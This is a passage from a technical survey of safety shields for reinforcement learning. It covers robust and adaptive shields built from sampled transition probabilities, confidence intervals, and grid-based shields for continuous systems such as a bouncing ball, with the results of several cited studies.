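| Samples of each step | Worst-case risk of ten steps, Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
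|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 15% | 0.5% |

If this is the only route and p = 0.05, the designer needs about 1,900 samples of each step before any shield exists, even with the better intervals. With Hoeffding's inequality, 20,000 samples of each step are not enough.

The calculation also assumes that the unknown probabilities at the ten steps are unrelated. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption, called rectangularity, lets an algorithm find the worst case one state and action at a time. Without it, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. If a designer knows that the same wind blows along the whole wall, they can pool the 100 samples from each step into 1,000, which reduces the Clopper–Pearson figure from 63% to 9%. Jansen and colleagues pooled data this way when they counted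 a ghost's turns by zone instead of by position.

### What the confidence level covers

A confidence level of 90% means that, before sampling, the probability that all the intervals will contain the true values is at least 90%. The risk limit p is separate and applies to each run if the intervals contain the true values.

With a confidence level of 90% and p = 0.2, the probability that a single run fails is at most 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28, taken over the randomness in both the data and the run. The 0.1 accounts for the chance that the data were misleading. More runs do not average this out, because every run relies on the same model, and if that model is faulty, the true risk may exceed p in all of them.

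The confidence level also holds only if the environment stays the same. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) propose a second kind of interval that shifts gradually with new data and can follow a changing environment. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that these intervals don't come with such a confidence guarantee.

### Transitions nobody has seen

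No amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and a finite series of tails cannot show which is the case.

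A shield has the same problem with crashes. Even if a drone never crashes in 20,000 samples of hovering, the data can't rule out a tiny probability of crashing at each step. If it hovers forever, its worst-case probability of crashing is therefore 1.

Designers get around this with one of two assumptions. The first is that they know the graph of the MDP, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so any transition outside the graph has probability 0. The second is that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known value. If the lower bounds for all the next states seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other next state would have a probability below p_min, so the designer can treat the list of next states as complete with the chosen confidence.

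If an action has always led to the same state and d = 0.0001, this takes 194 samples for p_min = 0.05 and 986 for p_min = 0.01. Both assumptions have to come from outside the data. A designer who sets p_min too high may conclude that a rare crash is impossible.

### Learning from old flight records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions out. It must find a better policy using only a record of how an earlier policy, called the baseline, behaved. One method, SPIBB, improves on the baseline only where the record contains enough examples. Elsewhere it copies the baseline, including any dangerous behavior.

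Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield built from the same record. They assume that the designer knows the graph and which states are unsafe. Their shield uses two numbers:

- θ (theta) is the limit on the worst-case risk of a single action. The shield allows action a in state s if Q_rob(s,a) is below θ.
- κ (kappa) is the fallback margin. If no action in a state passes, the shield allows the one with the lowest worst-case risk and every other action within κ of it.

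With θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, the shield allows the first two actions in a state whose three actions have worst-case risks of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.50. It also corrects the baseline by setting the probability of each blocked action to 0 and dividing their original probability equally among the allowed actions.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, every action the shield allows has a true risk of at most θ if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The proof assumes that at least one action passes the test in every state, so it does not cover states where the fallback applies.

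The shield does not account for past risk, which Galesloot and colleagues justify by the work needed to track it. In effect, it applies the simple rule from the first drone example with Q_rob in place of Q_min, so θ limits the risk of each action rather than the risk of the whole run. With θ = 0.2, it would let the drone take both shortcuts even if the data were perfect.

The intervals that Galesloot and colleagues compute also do not quite match the theory. They centre each interval on an estimate that includes some imaginary observations of every possible outcome, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to the plain observed proportion. The stated confidence therefore does not strictly follow when real observations are few. The imaginary observations do make rare crashes look more likely, which is a cautious error.

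### The offline experiments

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield with a total error of 0.1 on four benchmarks. They added it to SPIBB and to DUIPI, a method that penalizes actions whose value is uncertain. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with new data and recorded the average score across all repetitions and across the ten worst.

| Benchmark | States | θ | Result with the shield |
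|---|---|---|---|
| Random models with traps | 50 | 0.2 | slightly negative scores with little data, but better than without the shield |
| Wet Chicken, a boat above a waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | average score above zero |
| Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 | almost no policies with a negative score |
| PAC-MAN, a 7-by-7 maze with two ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 | worst 1% of repetitions better than the unshielded average |

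The PAC-MAN result held for every size of data set. The shield generally helped most when data were scarce and in the worst repetitions, where an unlucky sample would otherwise have misled the learner. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods had similar scores, so the shield did not prevent the learner from finding good policies.

In Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from small data sets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Unshielded policies learned from the same amount of data also missed the goal and took unsafe actions, so shielding was still an improvement. However, the shielded policies violated the safety requirement, which was to reach the goal without falling into a hole. The shield could not prevent this because it only checks whether the agent could still reach the goal safely from its current position. An agent that wanders on safe ice forever passes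 that check at every step, like the robot that waits at the dock.

The scores are only indirect evidence of safety. Unsafe states carried a negative reward and all other states a reward of zero or more, so a policy with a negative score is sometimes unsafe, but a policy with a positive score may be too. Galesloot and colleagues do not report the actual risk of the policies, or how often the shield had to use its fallback. It probably did so often in PAC-MAN, because bringing the half-width below 0.01 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 50,000 samples of an action even with d = 0.0001, and the maze's data are spread over more than 100,000 states. If so, the good PAC-MAN result comes more from choosing the actions that look least risky than from the proven limit.

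A fixed θ also became too loose as data accumulated. The intervals narrowed and the worst-case risks fell, so the shield allowed more actions, and in some benchmarks the shielded baseline scored lower. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen θ to work well with small data sets, where the wide intervals added a further safety margin.

### Budgets that hold for every plausible model

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues limit the risk of the whole run by extending the risk budget to robust MDPs. The agent again divides its budget b among the possible next states, but the average next budget must now stay within b even under the worst probabilities in the sets:

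Σ d(a) · max Σ P(s,a,s′) · b(a,s′) ≤ b.

The outer sum is over actions, the inner sum is over next states, and the maximum is over the permitted probabilities. Each budget b(a,s′) must be at least U(s′), which is now an upper bound on V_rob(s′). The budgets may also depend on the action, so a drone that tosses a coin before the first crossing can have one budget at the second crossing if it took the shortcut and another if it took the detour.

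Consider the two crossings with p = 0.2, where each shortcut and the landing have an estimated crash probability of 0.1. With about 12,400 samples of each action and d = 0.0001, the half-width is 0.02, so the worst-case crash probability is 0.12. A drone that takes only the first shortcut then has a worst-case risk of

0.12 + 0.88 · 0.12 ≈ 0.226,

which is over the limit, although its true risk is 0.19. The shield does not close the shortcut completely. It lets the drone take the shortcut up to 76% of the time and makes it take the detour otherwise, which brings the worst case to exactly 0.2. To allow the shortcut every time, the designer would need about 160,000 samples, because the true risk is so close to the limit.

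The construction is proven to be sound, meaning that every policy that follows the shield keeps its risk within p for all probabilities in the sets. It is also proven to be optimal for the robust MDP if U equals V_rob exactly, meaning that for every policy that is safe under all those probabilities, the shield allows one that earns at least as much. A shield built on a simplified safety model needs a further condition on the abstraction. If the sets contain the true probabilities, soundness carries over to the real environment. Optimality carries over only approximately, because a policy that is safe in reality may be unsafe under other probabilities in the sets.

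### Where the reward goes

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also bound how much reward the shield can cost compared with the best policy that is safe in the real environment. For discounted rewards, the loss is at most a fraction ε of the whole range of possible returns, where

ε = e / (e + p − U(start)) + γᵀ + (Tη + g) / (m + Tη + g).

Here γ is the discount factor, and T is a number of steps chosen to minimize the total. The loss has three sources.

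- U may be higher than V_rob. The largest difference is e, and it matters most when U at the start is already close to p. More computation reduces it.
- The sets may contain probabilities far from the true ones. The largest distance is η, and g is the largest resulting difference between V_rob and the true V_min. Only more data reduce these. Their effect is smaller if some policy stays below the limit by a comfortable margin m in the worst case.
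- The proof follows the best policy for T steps and then switches to a safe one. The term γᵀ is the cost of switching, and it shrinks as T grows, but a larger T also gives the errors in the model more time to add up.

The bound implies that the loss disappears as data accumulate, but it is far too loose to predict the loss in practice. Suppose γ = 0.95, m = 0.05, and e and g are negligible. With η = 0.01, the best choice of T gives ε ≈ 0.96, which rules out almost nothing. Reducing ε to 0.15 requires η = 0.0001, which would take hundreds of millions of samples of each action under Hoeffding's inequality.

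### The robust-budget experiments

The experiments used two versions each of three familiar tasks: media streaming, the colour-bomb grid and PAC-MAN. In the second version of PAC-MAN, called slippery, the player moved in an unintended direction 10% of the time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state of the safety model and built Clopper–Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They compared four shields:

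| Shield | What the designer knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | all transition probabilities | safe, and the standard for reward |
| Point estimate | observed proportions, treated as exact | often high reward, but frequent violations with small and moderate samples |
| Robust, graph known | intervals and possible transitions | safe wherever a shield existed, with low reward at first |
| Robust, graph unknown | intervals and p_min | the same, but with a minimum number of samples to learn the graph |

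At the smallest sample sizes, the robust shields sometimes did not exist. In slippery PAC-MAN, even the safest plan had a worst-case risk above the generous limit of 0.5. More samples solved the problem, and with enough of them, agents using the robust shields earned nearly as much reward as agents using the exact one.

The shield based on point estimates used the same budget method as the exact shield, which provably keeps risk within the limit, but it treated the observed proportions as the true probabilities, without intervals to allow for sampling error. If a crash with a true probability of 5% does not occur in the first ten samples, which happens 60% of the time, such a shield treats the action as harmless. In the first version of PAC-MAN, the agent earned a high reward with this shield, but its risk exceeded the limit.

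The safety measurements are coarse. Each evaluation consisted of 15 runs, averaged over three repetitions, so a single failure among the 45 runs counts as 2.2%. The measurements can expose large violations but can't confirm that a shield meets the limit of 0.01 used in one version of the colour-bomb task. For that version, the evidence that the robust shields meet the limit is the proof.

The tested program also gave the agent less freedom than the optimality theorem allows. It assigned every next state its minimum U plus the same surplus, much as ProSh does, instead of letting the agent divide its budget. Part of the reward lost in these experiments may therefore come from this shortcut and not from a lack of data.

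Sampling every action in every state also requires a simulator, because a real robot could not collect such data safely. The plain colour-bomb grid has 225 states and 5 actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair requires 22.5 million steps, many of them next to bombs.

### Robust multi-strategies

Huynh and colleagues compute multi-strategies for interval MDPs with the same kind of program used for exact probabilities. Even the riskiest choices among the allowed actions must now meet the requirement under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

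In their example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.78, while a medium action is safer but has to be used twice. With intervals of ±0.1 around the estimates, the solver allows only the fast action, whose worst case is 0.68. With ±0.05, it allows both. Wider intervals affect the medium action more because the uncertainty applies to both steps. If each medium step succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.9, for example, the two together have a higher estimated probability of success than the fast action (0.81 against 0.78), but their worst case is 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the requirement.

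There are two ways to encode the worst case in the program. The first is to write a separate constraint for each extreme distribution, in which the adversary has pushed the probabilities as far as the intervals allow. The number of these distributions can grow exponentially with the number of next states. The second is to use linear-programming duality, a standard technique that replaces these constraints with a few extra variables for each transition. Both methods give equally permissive results, but they differ in speed.

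| Model | States | Share of actions kept | Time, listing extremes | Time, duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 99% | 145 s | 4 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 411 | 97% | 46 s | 219 s |
| Obstacle grid | 11,336 | 74% | 1.4 s | 3.7 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | over 99.9% | 0.7 s | 3 s |

The shares count only states with at least two actions. In the aircraft model, where actions have many possible outcomes, listing the extremes took 2.8 million constraints, while duality took about 60,000. In the other models, actions have few outcomes, so the list stays short.

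These figures show that a robust guarantee can leave a lot of freedom, but not how much the uncertainty removes. Huynh and colleagues took the intervals as given, did not vary their width in the benchmarks, and compared the results only with single policies. They also did not train an agent inside a multi-strategy. Reed and Lahijanian had already built a shield from an interval MDP for systems with continuous states in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024). Their shield keeps a set of safe policies to which no more can be added, whereas Huynh and colleagues maximise the number of allowed actions.

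The two crossings show how differently uncertainty affects the three constructions. The limit is 0.2 throughout, set as θ in the first row and as p in the others.

| Construction | Exact probabilities | Intervals of ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| θ-shield | both shortcuts (risk 0.271) | no shortcuts |
| Robust budget | either shortcut, and a small chance of the other | the first shortcut up to 76% of the time |
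| Robust multi-strategy | one shortcut, chosen in advance | no shortcuts |

The θ-shield doesn't limit total risk, but the uncertainty happens to hide this. As the data improve, it goes from too strict to unsafe, while the other two shields become more permissive and keep total risk within p. The budget shield loses the least because it can sometimes allow a risky action.

### Trying again with more data

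A designer who finds that no shield exists will likely collect more samples and try again. This undermines the guarantee if it rests on ordinary confidence intervals. Each interval is reliable for a number of samples fixed in advance, but a designer who checks after 100 samples and again after 200 has two chances to be misled. Stopping as soon as the result looks acceptable increases the risk, because a chance run of harmless samples makes the method more likely to find a shield.

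Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier methods for computing risks from samples. They prove that, for the common types of interval and a small enough error, some transition probabilities guarantee that endless rechecking will eventually produce a wrong interval.

One remedy is to divide the error among the attempts as well. A designer with a total error of 0.1 could allot 0.05 to the first attempt, 0.025 to the second, and so on. Dividing the error this way is safe but wasteful, because it treats each attempt as a new experiment even though most of the data are the same. The designer can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the chosen probability, however often the designer checks the data and whenever they stop. These intervals are only slightly wider than ordinary ones. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, a tool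 built on confidence sequences needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

Rechecking becomes routine when the designer recomputes the shield while the agent is learning, as Brorholt and colleagues do with a shield that uses the same θ and κ.

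## Shields updated while the agent learns

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects all its samples before building one shield, so nothing protects the agent during data collection. Brorholt and colleagues instead build the model and the shield while the agent learns, using data from the agent's own experience. The shield improves as the data accumulate.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to show that an action is safe. In the previous section's example, a shield with Hoeffding intervals and a limit of 20% allows an action with an estimated risk of 5% only after 221 samples. If the agent has tried the action 100 times when the designer computes the shield, the shield blocks it. The agent then collects no more samples of that action, so the shield never unblocks it, even if the true risk is far below the limit.

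More training does not help, because the shield prevents the agent from collecting the missing samples. A robust shield blocks an action the agent has hardly tried just as it blocks one that has often failed. The online shield of Heck and colleagues also starts strict and loosens between runs, but it avoids this problem because its designer already knows the transition probabilities.

### Worst-case and best-case readings

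One remedy is to read the intervals differently. With a limit of 20%, a robust shield blocks an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, because it goes by the 30%. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows the action. To compute the optimistic figure, the designer replaces the adversary with a helper who picks the most favourable probabilities:

Q_opt(s,a) = the smallest Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_opt(s′) that the intervals permit,

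V_opt(s) = the smallest Q_opt(s,a) over the available actions a.

If an optimistic shield allows an action that is too risky, the agent takes it, and the failures raise the estimated risk until the shield blocks the action. But this can take many failures. If the true risk is 25% and the shield's limit is 20%, the lower end of a Hoeffding interval typically passes the limit only after about 1,980 samples, about 495 of them failures. A robust shield avoids those failures, but if it blocks an action that is safe enough, the agent never gathers the data that would correct the mistake.

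### The algorithm

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Every episode, meaning one run of the task, begins in the same starting state. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far, and compute a shield from the estimate.
2. At each step of an episode, take the allowed action that the agent rates highest. With probability 0.05, instead pick an action at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
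3. Update the agent's rating of the action by Q-learning, and add one to the count for the transition that occurred.
4. After 1,000 episodes, return to step 1.

The shield uses the θ and κ rule that Galesloot and colleagues apply to offline data. By default, it is robust, with θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, and measures risk over the next 100 steps.

The first shield is built without data, so almost no actions pass the θ test. It may still block very little, because when all actions look about equally dangerous, they all lie within κ of the safest-looking one and the fallback allows them. The shield becomes more restrictive later, once familiar actions have narrower intervals than unfamiliar ones.

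For step 1, Brorholt and colleagues compare point estimates, Hoeffding intervals and the linearly updating intervals from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, which are the default. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives a simple form of the update. The designer chooses a starting interval and a weight n for it. If a transition then occurs k times in N samples, the new interval is

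lower end = (n · old lower end + k) / (n + N),

upper end = (n · old upper end + k) / (n + N).

With a starting interval from 0 to 1 and n = 10, five crashes in 100 samples give an interval from 4.5% to 13.6%. The action from the first example would therefore meet the 20% limit after 100 samples. Brorholt and colleagues use a version that gives the old interval less weight when new data contradict it.

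These intervals carry no confidence guarantee. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 samples of a 5% risk, the interval is 0.1 percentage points wide but a typical sampling error is 0.2 points, so the interval will often miss the true value, though not by much. The Hoeffding version has a guarantee, but only for each shield separately, because it does not divide the permitted error among successive updates.

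### Exploring outside the shield

The random actions in step 2 keep data coming in about blocked actions. They also mean that the shield guarantees nothing during training. Suppose there are four actions and the shield blocks one of them. The agent takes the blocked action in 0.05/4 = 1.25% of its steps, so it does so at least once in

1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰ ≈ 72%

of all episodes that last 100 steps.

Some risk is unavoidable in this setting because, without prior knowledge about safety, no method can guarantee that even the first step of learning is safe (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020, *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*). But the algorithm keeps taking blocked actions at the same rate until training ends, including those that have already failed many times. Brorholt and colleagues suggest steering the random choices towards states and actions with few samples, so that the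 agent would less often repeat risks it has already measured.

Another version explores only allowed actions. Its agents generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some test environments, but in two others, antlion and gravity, the agents missed more rewarding routes.

### Five environments

The study covers 21 configurations of the settings, each with 100 repetitions, in five environments:

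| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | walk around a predator, with a chance of slipping towards it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | reach one of several goals without falling into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | choose a safe road or a more rewarding, risky one, then follow it for 100 steps |
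| Gravity | 2,000 | visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it |

Brorholt and colleagues compare the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent that loses reward for failures, and with a shield that follows the same rule but uses the true transition probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many failures during training as the shield with the true probabilities, even though it started without any probabilities.

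In crossroads, the unshielded agent learned to take the risky road because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. It earned 9.57 and failed in 40.1% of episodes. With the default adaptive shield, the agent took the safe road, earned 5.12 and never failed.

This success depended entirely on how far the shield looked ahead. With 6, 12, 25, 50 or 75 steps, the shielded agent earned the same 9.57 as the unshielded one and failed just as often. With 100 steps or more, the failures disappeared. The danger on the risky road must lie mostly near its end, since the risk within 75 steps was below the 5% limit. With a shorter look-ahead, the agent is already on the road and cannot turn off by the time the shield detects the danger.

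The look-ahead had a more gradual effect in gravity, where the unshielded agent earned 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the true model, the shielded agent earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%.

| Look-ahead of the adaptive shield | Reward | Episodes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
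| 150 steps | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

These figures give a rough measure of how much safety or reward the agent loses when the probabilities are unknown. At 100 steps, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the shield with the true model, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. At 50 steps, the agent earned about the same reward but failed three times as often.

A longer look-ahead makes the shield stricter because each added step can add risk while the limit stays at 5%. Some of that added risk comes only from wide intervals rather than real danger. The length of the look-ahead mattered much less in the other three environments. Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so looking further ahead changed nothing. In sinkholes, failures stayed between 3.3% and 3.9% at every setting.

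The shield's look-ahead should cover the longest delay between a decision and its consequences, but the designer may not know that delay if the environment is unknown.

### Why the robust shield was not the safest

In the aircraft environment, agents with the default robust shield learned policies that failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues found that robust estimates did not give the safest policies there. The agent first finds an imperfect route and flies it often, which narrows the intervals along it. That route then looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried, so the shield forces the agent to stay on it.

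The fallback rule makes this possible. Suppose the agent has climbed 400 times with an estimated risk of 15%, and has descended five times without a failure. With the Hoeffding intervals used above, the worst-case risk is 26% for climbing and over 99% for descending. If the limit is 20%, both actions exceed it, so the fallback allows only climbing, even though descending may be safe. An optimistic shield would allow both, so the agent could learn whether descending is safe.

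The other plane moves at random, so the agent needs more data here than in environments with fixed obstacles. The shield therefore relied mostly on the fallback throughout training. The agent using this shield took slightly more risk, and so received slightly more reward, than the agent whose shield used the true model.

This result is the opposite of what people usually expect from robust shields. Worst-case estimates make a shield cautious if some action passes the test. If no action passes, the shield only ranks them, and it favours the actions the agent has taken most often.

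### What happens after an update

In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the agent's reward dropped when the algorithm replaced the shield. The largest change came with the first update, after 1,000 episodes. The agent had learned its ratings under one set of allowed actions and then had to work with another, as if someone had changed the environment. Its reward recovered as it adapted.

The timing of the updates also affected the final policies, except in crossroads. The next table gives each policy's reward, with its probability of failure in brackets.

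| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0%) |
| 500 | 14.99 (10.5%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

No update interval was best in every environment. More frequent updates made the aircraft policies less safe, which fits the explanation above, since an early update confines the agent to a route before it has tried many others. But in sinkholes, reward was highest with updates every 500 episodes, and in gravity, less frequent updates brought more reward and usually more failures.

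The estimated model also improved most at the first update. After that, the agent mainly revisited the same transitions, so the average error over the whole model barely fell. This may not be a defect, because a shield doesn't need accurate probabilities for dangerous places that the agent never visits. In antlion, however, agents with robust shields reached the goal along narrow paths, while the unshielded agent and the agent with the true model explored more widely around their paths. An agent whose shield used point estimates hardly left the starting area.

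Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually tightening it, but they have not tested this. The approach would concentrate failures at the beginning of training, which may be acceptable for a cheap robot but not for an aircraft.

### Learning the structure as well

The idea of replacing a shield at regular intervals is older. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) applied it to traffic lights, where an accident on a motorway can suddenly change the flow on smaller roads. The shield's designer also has to know the possible transitions in advance.

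Dynamic shielding removes that requirement. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm that arranges all recorded action sequences in a tree and merges branches that seem to behave alike. For example, a robot in a grid might go up, then left, and hit a wall when it goes left again. If the algorithm has merged "up, left" with "left, up", the shield blocks a move left after either sequence, although the robot has hit the wall only once.

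The standard algorithm merges branches unless the data contradict the merge. With little data, it merges too many, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues merge two branches only if they share a long enough continuation. They also treat every action without a recorded outcome as safe. This lets the agent keep exploring, but the shield can't block a new kind of mistake until the agent has made it at least once. Their proof of safety applies only in the limit, after the agent has explored enough, and it assumes that all randomness comes from events the shield can observe.

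Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 repetitions each. In a car-racing task, the number of training episodes with a violation fell by about 77% compared with no shield. In a grid with a second robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controllers were slightly worse, staying safe in 73% of test episodes compared with 80% without a shield. They suggest that the merging blocked some useful exploration. The extra computation took up to about two and a half hours.

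In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn both the structure and the probabilities of an MDP, and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. During training, they assume that an untried action leaves the agent as safe as before, but in the final shield they assume that it is unsafe. They say that making the second assumption earlier "would prohibit exploration". The agent explores at random only among the actions that the shield allows. This restricts it less than a robust shield would, because untried actions are still allowed.

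The experiments used 24 grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits. In some of the larger grids where the direct route ran beside the pits, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as many as unshielded agents needed. These shielded agents still fell into pits regularly at first. In grids where the pits were further from the best route, the shield made almost no difference.

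### Starting from a safe region

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) allows only the action with the lowest estimated risk when a state is new, and more as the agent revisits it. The agent starts with a rough model of its own movements, which it builds on, and can observe which nearby states are dangerous. The method reduced the share of learning episodes that failed from 36.48% to zero in a slippery grid, and from 52.69% to 10.77% in a PAC-MAN game.

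The method also shortens its look-ahead as visits accumulate, eventually to a single step. The crossroads and gravity results suggest this is dangerous wherever a choice has delayed consequences.

Roderick and colleagues let an agent gather evidence about an action without taking it. They compare the agent to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground. The designer supplies a set of actions that are safe from the start and a measure of how similarly any two actions behave. If two actions behave identically, a sample of one counts as a sample of the other, so the agent can collect the samples needed to unblock an action while staying within the safe set. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout training and learns a nearly optimal safe policy. The guarantee depends on the designer's measure of similarity, which may be as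 hard to obtain as the missing probabilities.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) also expands an initial safe region, but the agent has to discover which states are dangerous, and the transition probabilities are known. Brorholt and colleagues address the opposite case. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, the agent can judge a state before visiting it because the method assumes that danger changes smoothly from one place to the next. A state joins the region only if the agent can reach it and return without leaving states that it believes to be safe. The method suits a rover that can predict how it will skid but has no map of the hazards.

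## A bouncing ball and the cost of a coarse grid

The shields described so far work on a finite list of states. A ball's height and velocity can take infinitely many values, so the shield treats each cell of a grid as one state. It has one list of allowed actions per cell, so it can allow an action only if it is safe from every point in the cell.

Suppose a robot moves along a line where positions from 0 up to but not including 1 are safe. It can stay put or advance by 0.1. The exact shield allows it to advance from any position below 0.9.

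With cells of width 0.25, the last cell runs from 0.75 to 1. Advancing is safe from 0.8 but not from 0.95, so the shield blocks it in the whole cell. Advancing from the cell before always leaves the robot below 0.85, so the shield allows it there. The shield therefore allows advancing only below 0.75, and blocks it in a sixth of the positions from which it is safe.

Cells of width 0.1 lose nothing, because one of their edges falls exactly at 0.9. Smaller cells can be worse. With twelve equal cells, each about 0.083 wide, the edges on either side of 0.9 are at 0.833 and 0.917, so the robot may advance only below 0.833.

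Ten cells are enough for this line. A robot on a floor would need 100 cells at the same resolution, and a drone described by three position and three velocity values would need a million. With 100 cells per dimension, the drone would need 10¹² cells.

### Keeping a ball in the air

The 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues uses a bouncing ball as its main example. A player must keep the ball bouncing for 120 seconds with as few hits as possible. Every 0.1 seconds, the player either hits the ball downwards or does nothing, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. At each bounce, the ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed. The player fails if the ball almost stops on the ground.

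If the ball falls from 5 metres and loses 15% of its speed when it bounces, it rises to only 5 · 0.85² ≈ 3.6 metres. This is too low for the player to hit, and every later bounce is lower, so the ball is lost long before it stops. An agent trained without a shield, but with a penalty of 1,000 for losing the ball, hit it about 48 times per run and still did not play safely.

The shield comes from a safety game on a grid of heights and velocities. One cell leads to another under an action if some point in the first can end up in the second after 0.1 seconds. The removal algorithm from the water tank example then finds the safe cells. If the game includes every such transition, the resulting shield is also safe for the real ball.

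Finding every transition is the hard part, and for many systems with nonlinear motion, no algorithm can do it exactly. Brorholt and colleagues instead pick evenly spaced points in each cell, simulate the ball from each point for 0.1 seconds, and record where it ends up. For random events, they can either sample the possible outcomes or use the worst one, such as the greatest loss of speed.

### What sampling does to the guarantee

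Simulation finds only transitions that can occur, but it may miss some of them. If it misses one that leads to failure, the shield may allow a fatal action. Sampling can therefore make the shield too permissive, whereas the grid makes it too strict. With sampling, the safety proof no longer applies, and the evidence that the shield is safe is only statistical.

Brorholt and colleagues collected that evidence by running a randomly acting agent a million times under each shield. They also compared sampling with JuliaReach, a program that computes a region certain to contain every possible outcome.

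| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sampling, 4 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | a run failed |
| 0.02 | sampling, 16 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | no failures |
| 0.01 | sampling, 16 points per cell | 19 min | no failures |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24.5 hours | starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 hours | safe by proof |

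The grids had 900,000 and 3.6 million cells. JuliaReach produced no shield on the coarser grid, possibly because it overestimates the reachable regions, which adds to the strictness caused by the grid itself. On the finer grid, the proven shield and the sampled one largely agreed.

After a million runs without a failure, we can be 99% confident that fewer than about 6 runs in a million fail. This figure applies to the random agent. An agent that learns to hit the ball less often will spend more time near the limits of what the shield allows, where a missed transition matters most.

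In another model, a circuit that must keep its output voltage within half a volt of 15 volts, the two errors partly cancelled out. On a coarse grid, sampling two points along each dimension of a cell produced a shield that passed the million-run test. Sampling three or four points found more transitions, and the algorithm then judged the starting state unsafe. Some of the first shield's apparent permissiveness therefore came from transitions that the sampling had missed. Smaller cells solved the problem at every sampling density tested.

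Cell size also determined whether a shield existed in a cruise-control model, where a car must follow another without crashing. There was no shield with 190,000 cells. Halving the cell width in all three dimensions gave about 1.5 million cells and a shield, which took 13 minutes to compute.

*Uppaal Coshy* automates the method. For the ball, it analysed 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds and then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 regions. Merging saves memory without changing what the shield allows. An agent trained under this shield needed about 35 hits per run and did not lose the ball in 10,000 runs.

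The edge of the grid can cause needless blocking too. A very fast ball can leave the range of velocities the grid covers, and the designer has to decide whether to count this as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a fast ball, even though it is in no danger of stopping.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

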